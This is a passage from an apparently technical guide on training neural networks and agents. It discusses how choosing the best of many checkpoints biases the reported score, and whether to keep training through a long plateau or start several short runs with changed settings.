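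Choosing the highest score also introduces a bias that grows with the number of checkpoints. If seven equally good checkpoints each answer the same 3,000 questions, and any two differ on 20% of them, the highest score will be about 0.8 percentage points too high on average. The rough correction to the HotpotQA figures above comes from this estimate. Comparing every epoch of a very long run on a small validation set would make the bias much larger. It helps to test fewer, more widely spaced checkpoints, then compare the best two or three on new cases.

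If the agent's answers are partly random, testing it several times on each case also reduces the measurement error. The cases must still be varied, because ten attempts at one kind of task don't measure performance on other kinds. The validation set also needs a fixed number of rare cases, since a random sample of 500 contains only about five examples of a kind that makes up 1% of the data.

### One long run or several short ones

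Suppose a network fitted its training data long ago and its validation accuracy has been flat since. There is enough computation for 100,000 more steps, which one could use to continue the run or to start ten new runs of 10,000 steps each.

Let p be the chance that continuing brings the hoped-for improvement, and q the chance that any one short run does. If the short runs succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is

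1 − (1 − q)^10

The short runs are the better choice once q exceeds 3.5% if p = 30%, or 6.7% if p = 50%, so a long run needs strong justification.

But ten runs with the same settings are far from independent. If the general rule takes about 80,000 steps to appear with those settings, all ten will probably fail. The short runs make sense only if they change something that could shorten the delay. Kataria's formula for modular arithmetic roughly indicates how large the change must be. Doubling both the learning rate and the weight decay would reduce 80,000 steps to about 36,000, still far too long for a short run. Doubling the data as well would reduce it to about 8,800, and raising the two settings tenfold without adding data would reduce it to about 5,800. Other tasks will have other exponents, but small changes are unlikely to shorten a very long delay enough.

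A researcher can also combine the two options, because a saved run can continue later. How long to wait before switching depends on how the chance of an improvement changes with time. The delays in Kataria's runs ranged from 100 steps to more than 100,000, so it is reasonable to measure the wait in doublings. Suppose that each doubling of the time spent on the plateau has a 10% chance of bringing the improvement. Going from 5,000 steps to 10,000 takes 5,000 more steps, while going from 40,000 to 80,000 takes 40,000 for the same chance. If a new run of 10,000 steps with different settings has a 5% chance, two such runs take 20,000 steps and together have just under a 10% chance. Waiting is then the better use of computation until the plateau has lasted about 20,000 steps, and new runs are better after that.

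The 10% and the 5% are guesses, and different guesses would move the switching point a lot. The general pattern depends less on them. As long as the chance per doubling stays roughly constant, each further step of waiting is worth less than the one before, and the case for trying something else gets stronger.

A decreasing learning rate complicates this plan. Once the rate has fallen to nearly zero, further training will barely change the weights, and raising the rate again is a new intervention. Someone who may want to extend a run should keep the rate constant, as Ferraz and colleagues did, or save a checkpoint from before the decrease.

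Sometimes the choice of when to stop hardly matters. In the HotpotQA runs, training for seven epochs on one demonstration per question reached 52.1%, while three epochs on two demonstrations per question, with slightly fewer updates, reached 51.7%. With a difference this small, needing fewer demonstrations would be reason enough to prefer the first plan.

### Evidence that would justify waiting

The value of p cannot be determined from the flat curve, so it has to be estimated from knowledge of the task and the training set-up.

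The most useful evidence for training longer is a late improvement in an earlier run on the same kind of task, ideally with a similar model. Such evidence now exists for agents and for fine-tuning on long solutions, and it supports training for a few more epochs after validation loss reaches its minimum. It does not support continuing for a hundred times as long as it took to fit the data. The evidence for that comes mostly from small algorithmic tasks and artificial languages.

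Waiting also makes more sense if a compact rule covers the cases that the network still gets wrong, as in arithmetic, and the training data contain enough information to identify that rule. A pilot run with a smaller network can test the second condition using little compute, because a small network may learn the rule without delay, as in Song and Ye's experiments. If the small network doesn't learn the rule, the result is less informative, since the network may have been too small.

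Something, such as weight decay, must also still be able to change the network. Without weight decay, one should check that the training loss has not rounded to exactly zero, as it did in Prieto and colleagues' networks.

Progress on a harder test can justify waiting even when the main curve is flat. If accuracy on a held-out group of tasks has risen from 20% to 35% over the last few checkpoints, and the set is large enough that the rise is unlikely to be due to chance, p is much higher than one would estimate from the flat curve. If that accuracy has stayed at zero, as it did for two million steps in Wang and colleagues' composition task, the remaining computation is probably better used on different data or a different network.
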